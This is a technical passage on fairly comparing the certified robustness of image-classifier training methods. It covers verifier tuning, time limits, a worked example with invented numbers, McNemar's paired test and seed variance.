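The main risk in tuning a verifier is spending unequal effort on the networks being compared. If one network gets ten configurations and another gets one, the verifier has ten chances to find each proof for the first network and only one for the second. A group can make the comparison fair by using the default settings for every network, which shows roughly what an ordinary user would obtain, or by giving every network the same tuning budget, which brings the scores closer to true robust accuracy. Tuning on images outside the test set is still sensible, because it keeps the verifier's measured speed representative of new images.

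The competition takes a third approach and lets developers tune their own tools. This suits a contest between verifiers, but in a comparison of training methods it would make the results depend partly on the developers' skill. Ladner and colleagues reproduce a description of one entrant, SuperSimple, in which its developer presents it as a measure of what non-experts can verify without specialised tools or large computers.

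### Time limits and network size

A common time limit can favour small networks even when the settings are identical. Doubling the number of filters in successive convolutional layers roughly quadruples the multiplications between them, so each case takes longer to bound. A larger network also requires smaller batches, which slow the search further.

Kaulen and colleagues list average verification times for several architectures at 2/255, all with a 300-second limit. SABR networks took 10.6 seconds per image on the small CNN5 and 21.4 seconds on the wide CNN7, which has twice as many filters as the standard one. These averages imply that at most 3.5% of images on the CNN5 and 7.1% on the wide CNN7 could have reached the limit, so a longer limit could help the wide networks more. Among MTL-IBP networks, however, the narrow CNN7 took longest, at 16.6 seconds, so size is not the only influence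 on verification time.

One alternative is to limit the number of cases instead of the seconds. This would make the score less dependent on hardware, but it would ignore the time spent choosing each split. On an IBP-R network at 8/255, De Palma and colleagues found that FSB needed fewer cases than UPB on average (795 against 936, counting only images on which neither timed out) but took longer (243 seconds against 237), so FSB might do better under a limit on cases and UPB under a limit on seconds.

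Seconds on a named machine are the better unit for studying how long verification takes, because larger networks take longer to verify. When comparing robustness, the same time limit introduces a measurement error, because it can leave more inputs undecided for the larger network. A group can reduce this error by giving both networks more time, or it can report the share of undecided inputs and not rank networks whose ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap.

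### A protocol for two networks

The numbers in this example are invented. A group wants to compare networks A and B, trained with different methods, on 10,000 test images. Before running anything, it fixes the cascade (IBP, then CROWN, then branch and bound), the software versions, the settings, the GPU model and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Each GPU handles one image at a time, because the verifier would get through fewer cases per image within the limit if images shared a GPU. For every image, the group records the verdict and how long it took to reach.

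The common cascade and limit follow Mao and colleagues. The group could correct for startup time as the competition's organisers did. They ran each tool on tiny networks, took the shortest running time as overhead, and adjusted the limits to account for it. A few seconds of overhead hardly matter with a limit of 1,000 seconds but could largely determine the score at one second. The group should also switch off early stopping. De Palma and colleagues set a limit of 1,800 seconds for IBP-R but stopped sooner if an image seemed likely to time out. This saves computation but makes it impossible to tell whether the verifier would have settled the image in the remaining time.

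| Result after 1,000 seconds | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without perturbation | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| Refuted | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Proved robust | 6,400 | 6,250 |
| Undecided | 500 | 100 |

Network A has a certified accuracy of 64.0% and network B has 62.5%. Because the verifier left some images undecided, A's true robust accuracy is between 64.0% and 69.0%, and B's is between 62.5% and 63.5%.

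Undecided images also use most of the compute time. A's 500 timeouts take 500,000 seconds, or about 139 GPU-hours, if they run one at a time, while B's 100 take about 28 GPU-hours. Ten GPUs would finish A's timeouts in about 14 hours but use the same number of GPU-hours.

The recorded times are enough to plot certified accuracy against the time limit without running the verifier again. De Palma and colleagues plotted similar curves, showing the percentage of properties solved against running time, to compare branching rules. To keep the example simple, suppose that every refutation was found within the first second.

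| Time per image | A proved | A undecided | B proved | B undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2,400 | 4,500 | 5,300 | 1,050 |
| 10 s | 5,700 | 1,200 | 6,050 | 300 |
| 100 s | 6,200 | 700 | 6,230 | 120 |
| 1,000 s | 6,400 | 500 | 6,250 | 100 |

Network B has the higher certified accuracy at time limits up to 100 seconds per image, and network A has the higher at 1,000 seconds. A user with ten seconds per image would get more certificates from B, but a table that gave only the 1,000-second results, 64.0% for A and 62.5% for B, would lead that user to choose A.

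### Testing the difference

Whether A's lead of 1.5 points would hold on other images depends on sampling error. For a certified accuracy $p$ on $n$ randomly drawn images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.64\times 0.36}{10{,}000}}=0.0048$$

or 0.48 points. If the two networks had faced different random images, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.68 points. But both networks faced the same images, and certified networks tend to succeed and fail on the same ones.

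Mao and colleagues show how strong this tendency is. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 4,311 of the 10,000 images were certified for all six of their networks and 2,350 for none. If the networks had failed independently, the expected numbers would have been 507 and 35. Their full counts imply that two of these networks have different verdicts on an average of about 1,509 images. (An image certified for $k$ of the six networks separates $k(6-k)$ of the 15 pairs.)

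McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the images on which the verdicts differ. None of these papers applies it to certified accuracy, but it fits the problem well. Let $b$ be the number of images proved robust only for A and $c$ the number proved robust only for B. If neither network had an advantage, each of these images would be equally likely to fall on either side, and

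$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

would usually lie between −1.96 and 1.96. Suppose that $b=830$ and $c=680$. Then $z=150/\sqrt{1510}\approx 3.9$, which is strong evidence that A also has the higher certified accuracy on new images of the same kind, under the same verifier and limit. The standard error of the difference is 0.39 points instead of 0.68, a gain in precision that would otherwise take about three times as many images.

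Under the same test, some published leads mean little. In *CTBENCH*, the MTL-IBP network leads the STAPS network by 20 images at 2/255. That lead would reach $z=1.96$ only if the two networks differed on at most 104 images, but an average pair differs on about 1,509.

### When the result supports a ranking

The significant test result does not establish that A is more robust than B, because the test counts undecided images as failures. The ranges provide a first check. A has at least 6,400 robust images and B has at most 6,350, so A is more robust on this test set if the verifier is sound. At 100 seconds, the ranges overlapped (62.0% to 69.0% for A and 62.3% to 63.5% for B), so they would not have justified ranking the two by robustness.

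To check whether the claim extends to new images, the group can repeat the paired test under the assumption least favourable to A, counting all of A's undecided images as non-robust and all of B's as robust. Suppose that 60 of B's 100 undecided images were proved robust for A. Those 60 no longer separate the networks, so $b$ falls to 770. The other 40 now count for B alone, so $c$ rises to 720. This gives $z=50/\sqrt{1490}\approx 1.3$, which is too small to rule out chance. Because $b$ still exceeds $c$, A is certainly more robust on these 10,000 images, but the test does not show that A is more robust on new ones. This stricter test is an inference from the definition of an undecided image, not an established practice in the field.

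Ranking training methods requires several networks trained with each method. If scores vary normally between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.68 points, as for IBP at 2/255 in *CTBENCH*, two runs of the same method would differ by more than 0.76 points about four times in ten. With 1,509 differing verdicts, such a difference would be significant in the paired test. The two networks would in fact differ, but because of their seeds rather than the training method.

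Kaulen and colleagues count a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw across three seeds. This threshold filters out small leads but is still lenient. If two methods were equally accurate and each had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs, single runs of the two would differ by more than 0.5 points almost half the time. With three runs per method and the same standard deviation, a standard two-sample t-test at the 5% level would require the averages to differ by about 1.1 points for significance.

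The group could therefore credit A's training method with higher certified accuracy if three runs of each method gave A an average lead of 1.5 points with that much variation, and if both methods had been tuned equally. To conclude that A's method produces more robust networks, the group would also have to find that the lower ends of A's ranges are above the upper ends of B's.
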